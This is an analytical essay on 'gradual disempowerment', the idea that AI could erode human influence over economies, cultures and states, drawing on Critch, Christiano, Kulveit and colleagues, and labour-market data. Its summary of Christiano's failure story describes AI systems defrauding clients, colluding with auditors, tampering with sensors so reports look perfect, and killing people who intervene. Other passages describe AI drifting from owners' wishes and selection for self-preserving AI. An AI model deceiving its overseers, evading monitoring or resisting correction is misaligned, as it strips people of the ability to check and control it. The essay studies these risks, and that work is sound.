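In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano made a similar point about shutting such a system down. He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have nothing to fall back on, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

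In another version of Critch's story, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, so both safeguards last longer. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose influence. By the time people ask their governments to shut the network down, doing so would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

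The fastest version takes little more than a year. Automated organisations build free homes for huge numbers of people. They also give cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to existing homeowners, who might otherwise demand regulation as house prices fall.

Critch chose how these stories end, so their shared ending is weak evidence that a real economy would end the same way. The stories are useful because they show that directors, regulators and judges all depend on understanding enough of what a company is doing to restrain it. These safeguards could therefore all fail at about the same time.

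Competition gives companies a reason to automate and grow, but the last step, in which they stop sharing the proceeds with their owners, is the hardest to explain.

### Would an aligned company abandon its shareholders?

Christiano pressed Critch on this in the comments under the post. He argued that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, all for the shareholders' benefit. He asked at what point the company would start using its resources against them, and why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't just explain to the board what was going wrong.

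Critch replied that the board would have told it not to. In his scenario, the AI executive follows its instructions throughout. At first, it meets the directors regularly and they correct its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act alone more often. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder.

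Christiano considers this AI plainly misaligned. If it keeps the directors happy day to day while moving further from what they really want, it has the fault that alignment research is meant to prevent. An aligned system would serve their interests even when they weren't checking.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its owner wants. Critch thinks alignment is a matter of degree and that treating "almost perfect" as "perfect" is unsafe. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The calculation shows how small losses could compound over many decisions, but it assumes that every decision makes things slightly worse and that nobody corrects the errors.

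They also disagree about how much a competitor loses by caring about people. Christiano thinks the loss is very small. He imagines that the average saving rate is 99% but that he saves only 95% and spends the rest on things he values. He estimates that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, his wealth would grow about 6,900-fold and his share would fall by only 31%.

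Critch agrees that the cost of supporting humans is tiny in the long run. He worries more about the early years, when a company or country might gain by ignoring human values. He imagines two countries whose cultures both want to preserve those values. One has a subculture that cares mainly about efficiency, which makes that country more productive, and the other country copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm either country's leaders, but the steps accumulate until the leaders can't reverse them.

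Christiano asked why the efficient subculture would get ahead, given that people who care about human flourishing can also invest and seek influence. Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared values find it easier to cooperate. Christiano objected that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese rival, just so the world could have more of the product, would lose money and shrink. Critch answered that companies could still make deals that benefited both sides. That is true, but it doesn't explain why companies indifferent to people would be better at making such deals than companies that care about people.

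Christiano's position therefore depends on two premises. AI systems must serve their owners' real interests even without supervision, and making them do so must not put a company at a serious disadvantage. Critch's position requires that unsupervised systems drift at least a little from what their owners want, because a board could stop supervising a perfectly aligned AI without losing anything. It also requires that supervision hold companies back enough to affect who wins, and that their boards be unable to agree to keep it.

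Christiano has the better argument about shareholders specifically. The ten firms in the earlier example harm one another, but each still keeps what it gains by delegating. Companies with perfectly aligned AI would likewise keep paying their shareholders, even if all of them would have done better by holding back. But perfect alignment with shareholders would not protect shared air and water, or people who own no shares. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) also disputes that owners are safe, rejecting the idea that owning the capital in a competitive AI economy would by default keep people in control of it.

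Christiano had also written a story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he published in April 2021 after Critch's post reminded him of it. In the story, factories, investment funds and armies all come to rely on machine learning. Some early systems cheat. For example, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond with more sensors, better audits and penalties for fraud discovered later. These measures work for a long time, but the economy becomes so complicated that only other machines can check whether they are still working. In the end, the machines tamper with the sensors so that every report looks perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

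In this story too, no country can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. But Christiano says that every machine in it is misaligned, because each tries to produce results that people will approve of rather than what they actually want. Competition keeps people using the machines, which do so much harm because they are misaligned. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested that neither Christiano's story nor Critch's would remain plausible if people fixed either the competition or the misalignment. Critch agreed. He and Christiano still disagreed, mostly about where more research would help. Christiano favoured making AI systems more trustworthy, while Critch wanted more work on helping companies and countries to cooperate.

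### Why the strength of selection matters

If competition favours delegation, the speed of the change depends partly on how much faster the delegating firms grow. Suppose that firms that delegate most decisions to AI start with 1% of total output and grow by 10% a year, while all other firms grow by 5%. The ratio of the delegating firms' output to the others' starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.10/1.05 each year, so the two groups are equal when (1.10/1.05)ᵗ = 99, after about 99 years. If the delegating firms grow by 50% a year instead, they reach half of total output after about 13 years.

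| Yearly growth of delegating firms (others grow by 5%) | Years until they produce half of output | Years until they produce 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 485 | 717 |
| 10% | 99 | 146 |
| 20% | 34 | 51 |
| 50% | 13 | 19 |

The growth rates matter much more than the starting share. If the delegating firms start with 0.1% of output instead of 1%, they reach half of output about 50 years later if they grow by 10% a year, but only six or seven years later if they grow by 50% a year.

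Over a century, people have time to see what is happening, argue about it and change the law several times. But if most of the economy changes in 13 years, a government might still be studying the effects when it happens. Christiano thinks caring about people costs very little, which puts him near the top of the table. For Critch's worry to come true, the gap would have to be larger, or small but long-lasting.

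Firms can also lose share without getting poorer. In the 99-year case, the other firms end up producing more than 100 times as much as when they started. In the 13-year case, their output almost doubles. They are losing only in the second of Bostrom's two senses. That could still be dangerous if the faster-growing firms used their larger share to outbid everyone else for land and energy or to influence governments.

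The illustration leaves out firms that change their minds. If other firms copied the delegating ones, the growth gap would shrink, but delegation would spread faster. Delegation could spread more slowly if the early adopters got poor results, or if their advantage came mainly from customers who were curious about AI.

### What can hold competition back

Competition is often weaker than it is in these stories. One commenter on Critch's post objected that a large part of his imaginary economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies often have slack, meaning they can stay inefficient for years without going out of business. A large company with loyal customers or few rivals can keep human managers because its directors prefer them. Critch himself cites work showing that companies sometimes compete to raise standards, and that this varies by industry. But slack can run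 out, especially if a much faster rival enters the market.

Customers can also keep people in work by preferring human workers. Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?* quotes Bostrom as saying that some people already pay more for handmade goods, and that future customers might prefer human athletes, artists and lovers. *Superintelligence 17* compares Bostrom's prediction about wages with a more hopeful one from Tyler Cowen, who expects rich people who work well with machines to employ many others in personal roles. He thinks a doctor, for example, may matter more as a friend, persuader and coach than as a source of medical knowledge. But this protection depends on people having money to spend, and it doesn't apply where the customer is another machine, as in Alexander's story.

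People who own shares may not need jobs. *Superintelligence 18* doubts that most humans would end up poor in Bostrom's scenario. They should do well if they have some investments, don't lose much of them to theft or trickery, and don't have too many children. This doesn't help people who start with nothing.

Developers also have some choice over which AI systems survive. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will favour AI systems that preserve themselves, seek dominance and gather resources. *The Selfish Machine* replies that evolution becomes less like natural selection when intelligent, foresighted people direct it. It compares AI development to domestication, in which a dog breeder can choose gentle puppies even if fierce ones would do better in the wild. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that AI will acquire a wild animal's instincts. But breeders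 also compete. If customers wanted guard dogs, a breeder who saw the danger and insisted on gentle ones might go out of business.

Governments can change what competition rewards. In the illustration, a tax or safety rule that cut the delegating firms' growth from 10% to 6% would postpone the halfway point from 99 years to 485, though those firms would still grow faster than everyone else. Christiano adds that taxes already move far more money from high savers to low savers than his example would require. In Critch's story, such rules fail because countries compete to attract companies.

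The researcher Carl Shulman answered that a few powerful countries could stop that race, and would have every reason to if their AI advisers honestly warned them that it would kill everyone, including their own leaders. Critch was less confident. He estimated a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

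## The view that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them

Competition may explain why firms and states would hand decisions to AI, but not why they would then stop looking after people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well mainly because none of them could run without people. If AI can do the work instead, that reason for serving people disappears, even if no AI system ever schemes against anyone.

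The paper introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for the step-by-step loss of human influence over collective systems as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated takeover. Kulveit and colleagues also presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Cowen and Mowshowitz were debating this argument.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" in the broad sense, so a whole economy can be aligned with what people want. Their argument has six steps:

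1. Economies, governments and other large systems are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on people's labour and thinking.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
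4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If several systems become misaligned together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Eventually they might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

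The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because it allows for wars, famines and persecution and does not depend on existing systems being just. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours defends it in its guide *Gradual disempowerment* by pointing out that humanity has grown richer, longer-lived and far more numerous. Kulveit and colleagues, like Mowshowitz, add that even the worst past regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

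The second claim matters most. Voting, boycotts, strikes and donations are forms of explicit control, because people use them to push a system in a direction they have chosen. Implicit alignment means that institutions serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes, purchases or consent. For instance, a government may build schools because it needs skilled workers, even if nobody votes for schools. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it.

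Explicit control also relies on implicit alignment. A boycott works only if the customers have money that the company wants, and an election works only if soldiers and officials accept the result. People could therefore keep all their formal rights but achieve less by using them.

An institution that needs people may still treat them badly, however. Landowners depended on serfs, and plantation owners on slaves, but they got the work they needed by force. People gain influence when others need them and they can refuse. Institutions can also treat people well without needing them. Many states spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, so votes, family ties and moral beliefs evidently offer some protection by themselves. But pensioners live among working people who expect to need pensions themselves, and no society has yet had to rely on votes and moral beliefs to protect nearly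 everyone.

### The economy

The modern economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that, in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. These figures are linked because most people have money to spend only if they can earn it. A customer who buys a coffee relies on farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas, who serve the customer even though they work mainly for their own benefit.

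Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. Someone still has to decide what to calculate with a calculator. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such decisions as well as do the tasks, which would leave people with little work to move into. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Workers would gain little by striking if their employer could carry on without them. Industries that many people refuse to work in could use AI instead.

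Besides competitive pressure, the paper gives three reasons why firms would replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while using AI involves few equivalent costs. Finally, firms and students may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would leave fewer skilled people and make firms need AI sooner.

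80,000 Hours describes how this might eventually look to a company's directors. When the board tries to go against the advice of its AI systems, the share price plummets because the systems had a much better strategy. The directors still have the legal right to overrule the AI, but using it would do the company too much harm.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly to include beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They see ideas and habits as competing to spread from person to person. Some spread because they are useful, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes. Others exploit people's weaknesses. But every idea has needed human carriers, and communities that adopted very harmful ideas tended to lose out to others. This put a rough limit on how much harm a culture could do to its own members.

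AI could loosen this tie in two ways. It can produce and pass on ideas itself, so an ideology that was bad for people might survive without many human followers. It could also speed up cultural change. People took decades to learn to recognise spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, and they might not have that long to get used to convincing fake videos or charming AI partners. Few people get unlimited patience and affection from other humans, so many would have good reason to accept them from a machine.

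The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. This shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI system to another. But Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so human attention still played a large part in which patterns spread.

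Culture is the most speculative of the three cases. A company that sells AI companions still needs customers, at least as long as people have money. But that is a weak safeguard, because a product can attract people without doing them good. For example, the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were still using it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect human culture to become marginal, though not necessarily poorer. They compare it with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools, wider audiences and closer links between tribes, but little influence over the countries around them. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems produce culture mainly for one another, and people either can't understand that culture or are merely a resource in its conflicts.

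### The state

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the courts and offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

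The first way AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens is through taxes. If AI produces most of a country's wealth, the government can tax the profits of AI companies and has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled, healthy or productive.

The second is the security forces. Even a totalitarian ruler needs guards and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may stand aside during a coup. Automated weapons would fire when ordered, and automated surveillance could let the police stop a protest before it started. If people could no longer persuade the army or frighten the government, they would lose their last means of resisting it.

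The third is the law. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply rules, which softens some of the harsher ones. If AI drafts and interprets the law, the law may become so complicated that citizens need their own AI to deal with it.

States would still have strong reasons to automate. They compete with one another, they want cheaper administration, and many rulers would like officials who never take bribes or build a power base. At first, citizens might see less crime and better services. They would still vote, but the politicians they elected would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

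### How a failure in one system weakens the others

The three systems can correct one another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

One system's influence on another can work against people as easily as for them. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Money from an economy that no longer served people could likewise fund lobbying and advertising that kept it that way. The tobacco example is also evidence against this view, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking indoors. But that correction depended on doctors, journalists, officials and voters who still had influence.

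Using one system to repair another can also move the problem to the system doing the repair. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the government replaces people's wages with a monthly payment. People still have an income, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If it later becomes less responsive to them, they have no economic means of putting pressure on it. Similarly, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they can read.

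The third reason is that similar incentives affect all three systems at once. Companies want lighter regulation, states want stronger economies and armies, and some people who love their AI companions want others to stop disapproving.

The paper proposes measuring human influence, limiting and taxing AI, strengthening democratic institutions, and studying how to align whole societies. It predicts that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because people gain more by evading the rules as the forbidden uses become more valuable. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

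### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as they are now, or much richer, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy is wealthy.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first could turn into the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, all of which go to people. Later it produces 10,000 units, of which people get 300 and the rest goes to AI operations that do nothing for them. People's income has tripled, but their share has fallen from 100% to 3%. They can buy more of anything that has become cheap to make, such as entertainment, but the amount of land hasn't changed. If the same fraction of all spending still goes on land, its price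 rises 100-fold, and people's tripled income buys only 3% as much land as before. People could also end up able to afford less energy and raw materials if supply didn't keep up with demand.

The example assumes that people own neither the land nor the AI. Anyone who owned either would benefit from the growth, so the outcome depends heavily on whether people own capital.

Relative disempowerment would not obviously be bad. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could resemble a utopia where benevolent AI systems run society well and people flourish. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer choose what to use its resources for. People who care only about living standards could disagree, but they would still have to worry about whether the arrangement would last, since people could do little to defend it.

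Absolute disempowerment differs from collapse because the economy and the state keep working. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives an "accumulative" account of how collapse could happen, in which separate harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses gradually weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and people can no longer tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. Writers often treat the two accounts together, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) does. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's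 terms but illustrates it with the economic scenario from *Gradual Disempowerment*. The two problems need different remedies, however. Backup power and stronger cyberdefences would make Kasirzadeh's collapse less likely, but they would not help people living under a stable order that no longer served them.

### What oil states show

A few governments already depend much less than others on their citizens' work. These rentier states live largely on income from resources, usually oil, instead of taxes on their people. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. They suggest that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) similarly argue in *Position*, a paper about taxing AI, that governments living on AI revenue would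 lose their incentive to look after citizens.

Political scientists have argued about the evidence for more than twenty years. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. The pattern extended beyond the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments kept people content with low taxes and generous spending, they spent more on internal security, and their economies didn't produce the educated, specialised workforce that tends to demand democracy.

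Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this "resource curse" in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries can be misleading, because something else in a country's past may have made it both authoritarian and dependent on oil. A bad government might drive away every industry except oil, which has to stay where the oil is. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked individual countries over time, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

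In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies used to take much of the profit, and governments in developing countries captured it only after many of them took over their oil industries in the 1970s.

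Oil may also help democracy in some places. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argued that rich people have less to fear from elections if the government can pay for public services with oil revenue instead of taxes on the rich. Dunning's cases included Venezuela, which had elected governments for decades while depending largely on oil.

Resource income can probably make a government less accountable, but the effect seems to depend on who gets the money and what institutions already exist. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is. Most of the evidence for a resource curse is about autocracies that fail to become democracies, so it is much weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would decay if it began to rely on AI income.

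If Andersen and Ross are right, the analogy with AI works best where the government controls the income, either by owning the AI companies or by taxing a few large ones that can't leave. It works less well where the companies can move their profits abroad, which Irwin and colleagues note multinational technology firms already do. Such a government might also neglect its citizens, but it would be weak and dependent on the companies, whereas oil makes many rulers strong.

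Oil states also show that a government can stop needing its citizens' taxes and still provide for them. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens free schooling and health care but little say in how the country is run. They don't depend much on their citizens' labour either, because foreigners do most of the work in the private sector. This looks much more like relative disempowerment than absolute. It supports the claim that people lose influence when the state doesn't need them, but it is weaker evidence that the state stops serving them.

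Rulers of oil states still spend money on their people partly because they fear revolt. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending, much of it on housing, jobs and benefits. Despite his oil revenue, he still needed people's consent, as well as human soldiers and police. AI might remove both needs, so the danger is probably greater than the example of oil states suggests.

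No large democracy is currently close to funding itself from AI income. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood give a formula, quoted by Irwin and colleagues, for the most a government could raise from labour taxes as a share of GDP: L/(1 + εL), where L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. The table uses an illustrative value of 0.5 for ε.

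| Labour's share of income | Most that taxes on labour could raise, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 60% | 46% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% |

These are upper limits, and governments normally raise much less. The limit falls almost in step with labour's share, so a government would need other revenue to keep spending well before the last jobs disappeared. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use that governments would collect where people use the AI. They want governments to pass laws for this tax early, while governments still have an incentive to care about citizens. The tax could pay for public services, but it wouldn't make the state need workers again.

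### What the labour data show so far

The economic part of the argument begins with firms replacing people, and there is now some evidence on whether that is happening. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace.

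White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring, with few layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, that share hardly changed.

The researchers caution that AI may not explain all the missing jobs. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and many companies have been cutting back after hiring unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic. The timing supports this caution. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main white-collar industries had been losing jobs for three years, and that the decline began long before AI threatened more widespread losses.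 April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for AI to have changed hiring across the country.

In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, argues that the question is whether employment is where it would have been without generative AI, not whether it has fallen. Nobody can observe what employment would have been, so every estimate depends on an assumption about it. The figure of 1.5 million is based on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

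Comparisons between workers avoid some of this difficulty. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while experienced workers' employment stayed stable. The researchers controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, so struggling companies shouldn't explain this result. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces workers' tasks rather than helping with them, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

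This is better evidence that AI is involved, though it doesn't completely rule out other causes. Firms that expect hard times may stop hiring beginners first, and more so in some occupations than in others.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* seems to contradict this. Researchers measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. Both findings can be true, because beginners are a small part of the workforce and firms can stop hiring them for a few years without changing the overall mix very much. The Brookings data also end in about August 2025, and the AI systems firms now use are far more capable.

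The decline in entry-level hiring fits the paper's prediction that firms will stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace them. If firms train fewer beginners now, they will have fewer experienced workers in ten years, and less choice about whether to rely on AI. But an economy that is missing 1.5 million jobs and has added 4.4 million others still depends heavily on people's work.

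The data also provide little evidence about the next step, in which people who are no longer needed lose their influence. It would help to know whether workers are finding it harder to win better pay and conditions, and whether labour's share of income is falling. Irwin and Brown report that the economist Gene Sperling, an adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments for people who lose their jobs, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better treatment. Cash payments replace lost wages without restoring that bargaining power.

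RAISE US, a group founded by former Democratic commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Republican governor Eric Holcomb, is a sign that institutions still respond when people's jobs are at risk. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that the group started with more than $500 million and is working with four states on training and on incentives to keep people employed. Raimondo warns of unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy". The group's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so companies with a stake in selling AI are helping to shape the response.

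Good wages would not be strong evidence against gradual disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at those that remain. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers could do well until shortly before they lose most of their bargaining power, and the argument will be hard to test until late in the process.

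## The view that many owners, voters and states will keep one another in check

People may keep their influence over the economy and the state even if nobody needs their work. They would still own land and shares, vote, and live in countries that compete with one another. Some writers think this is enough to keep humans in control, because many actors have an interest in keeping control and none is strong enough to override the rest. These writers mostly accept that AI could do nearly all the work, but they don't accept that people would lose their influence as a result.

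### A society that doesn't collude

Tyler Cowen is optimistic because people rarely gang up on one another. A united society could force any terms on a single person by refusing to hire them, sell them food or rent them a home. Yet this hardly ever happens, except to extreme criminals. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen argues that there isn't enough collusion to take much from people who are vulnerable on their own.

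Cowen expects the same to be true of AI, and predicts "checks and balances forever". Systems in China seem unlikely to conspire with systems in America, and rich people don't conspire much either, especially across borders. People were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply in early 2025, so he also expects many people to own AI. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had seriously modelled the chance of worldwide collusion among AI systems.

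Zvi Mowshowitz replied that nobody had claimed the AI systems would collude. Competition can harm people without collusion, as it does in the earlier example of the ten firms.

In Mowshowitz's scenario, everyone has a powerful AI that obeys them. People who give their AI money and let it pursue a goal freely get more done than people who approve each step, so cautious people fall behind. Rivalry between the AI systems makes this worse. Mowshowitz concludes that people are the ones who would have to collude, by agreeing to keep some decisions for themselves. If Cowen is right that large groups rarely collude, people would probably fail to do this.

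Mowshowitz adds that checks and balances among humans do little for monkeys, which survive largely because many people want them to. But people, unlike monkeys, would start with votes, shares and standing in court. Cowen's argument is a good answer to the fear that machines or billionaires will band together to rob everyone else. To answer the fear of gradual disempowerment, he also has to show that people would have something to live on and bargain with, most obviously property, once their work was worth little.

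### Living on capital

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property can support people after they stop earning wages. If AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, people can quickly build more computers to run more AI systems, and competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them. If their pay stays high, governments can tax it at more than 50% and give the money to people. For example, if AI systems received 90% of all income and people received 10%, a 50% tax on the AI systems' income would leave people with 55%.

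Davidson also doubts that competition would force owners to give anything up. An owner can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it, and still collect the profits. He thinks money would also protect culture, because people would still be the paying audience even if AI produced most of what they watched and read. Jan Kulveit objected that an audience's tastes come largely from the culture around it, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what people want to buy.

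Many retirees already live on capital, often through index funds, which own a small piece of every company on a list. Kulveit doubts that such funds could keep up with a radically changing economy. He refers to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which examines why Europe's landed aristocracy fared so badly in the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new railways, canals and factories needed huge investments. Even so, within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor or irrelevant force.

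According to the essay, this happened because the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth came from new firms. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. An index fund that holds today's large companies could miss the growth of new firms in the same way. Investors also can't tell in advance how much a new venture will earn, so some of the gains stay with whoever runs it. If AI agents run such ventures and can keep money, they will gradually build up their own capital.

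Suppose people own all of an old economy worth 100, which grows by 3% a year, and 10% of a new one, which starts at 1 and grows by 30% a year. After 30 years, the old economy is worth 243 and the new one 2,620. People's wealth has grown fivefold, to about 505, but their share of the total has fallen from 99% to 18%. If they had owned half of the new economy, their share would have been 54%.

Something similar may have happened to the nobility. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, although another replied that most noble families no longer live on rents. A more fundamental objection is that the industrialists and their workers were not trying to enrich the aristocrats, whereas an AI aligned with its owner would be trying to enrich that owner. The equivalent would be each aristocrat entering the Industrial Revolution with a loyal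 staff of inventors and factory managers. The aristocrats' decline is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI reliably served its owners, and a better one if it didn't.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of monarchs in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He asked how kings who once owned everything and had absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act. Kulveit similarly notes that Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. People could likewise officially own a vast machine economy that they neither ran nor understood.

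Duvenaud thinks the owners might live in luxury for a long time. The danger would come later, after the economy had doubled so many times that land or energy became scarce. A family's acre might then seem criminally decadent to everyone else, because the same resources could run millions of artificial minds. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

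The comparison with monarchs is weaker than it seems, because English kings lost much of their power by force rather than by gradually becoming irrelevant. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many of his own subjects supported. Their successors also kept palaces and large incomes, so their disempowerment was relative, not absolute. The example does show that rulers can keep their titles long after losing the power that came with them.

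### Why other owners might leave people's property alone

People who live on capital need others to respect their ownership. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that AI systems would also have an interest in respecting ownership if the law let them own property and earn wages. Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where everything together is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the law to seize it all, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason the states don't do this is that people elsewhere would fear being next and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks abolished most private property after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%, although a civil war was also under way.

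Daniel Filan challenged this argument in episode 48 of AXRP (2026). Alaskans, he argued, produce things and are in much the same position as other Americans. People who produced nothing would be easy to single out. AI systems could take their property and assure every system still doing useful work that it was safe.

Assadi answered that any AI system may also become obsolete. If people lost their property once they were no longer useful, the least capable system still in work would expect the same when a better one replaced it. Such a rule is bad for anyone who plans to live on savings. This answer holds only if AI keeps improving after it has overtaken people and older systems can't upgrade themselves forever. Assadi asks, though, why people couldn't upgrade themselves too if that were possible.

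*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under current law, they argue, humans and AI systems would each do best by disempowering the other first. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could profit from many small deals instead. But Assadi notes that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. His own proposal doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is more relevant to gradual disempowerment.

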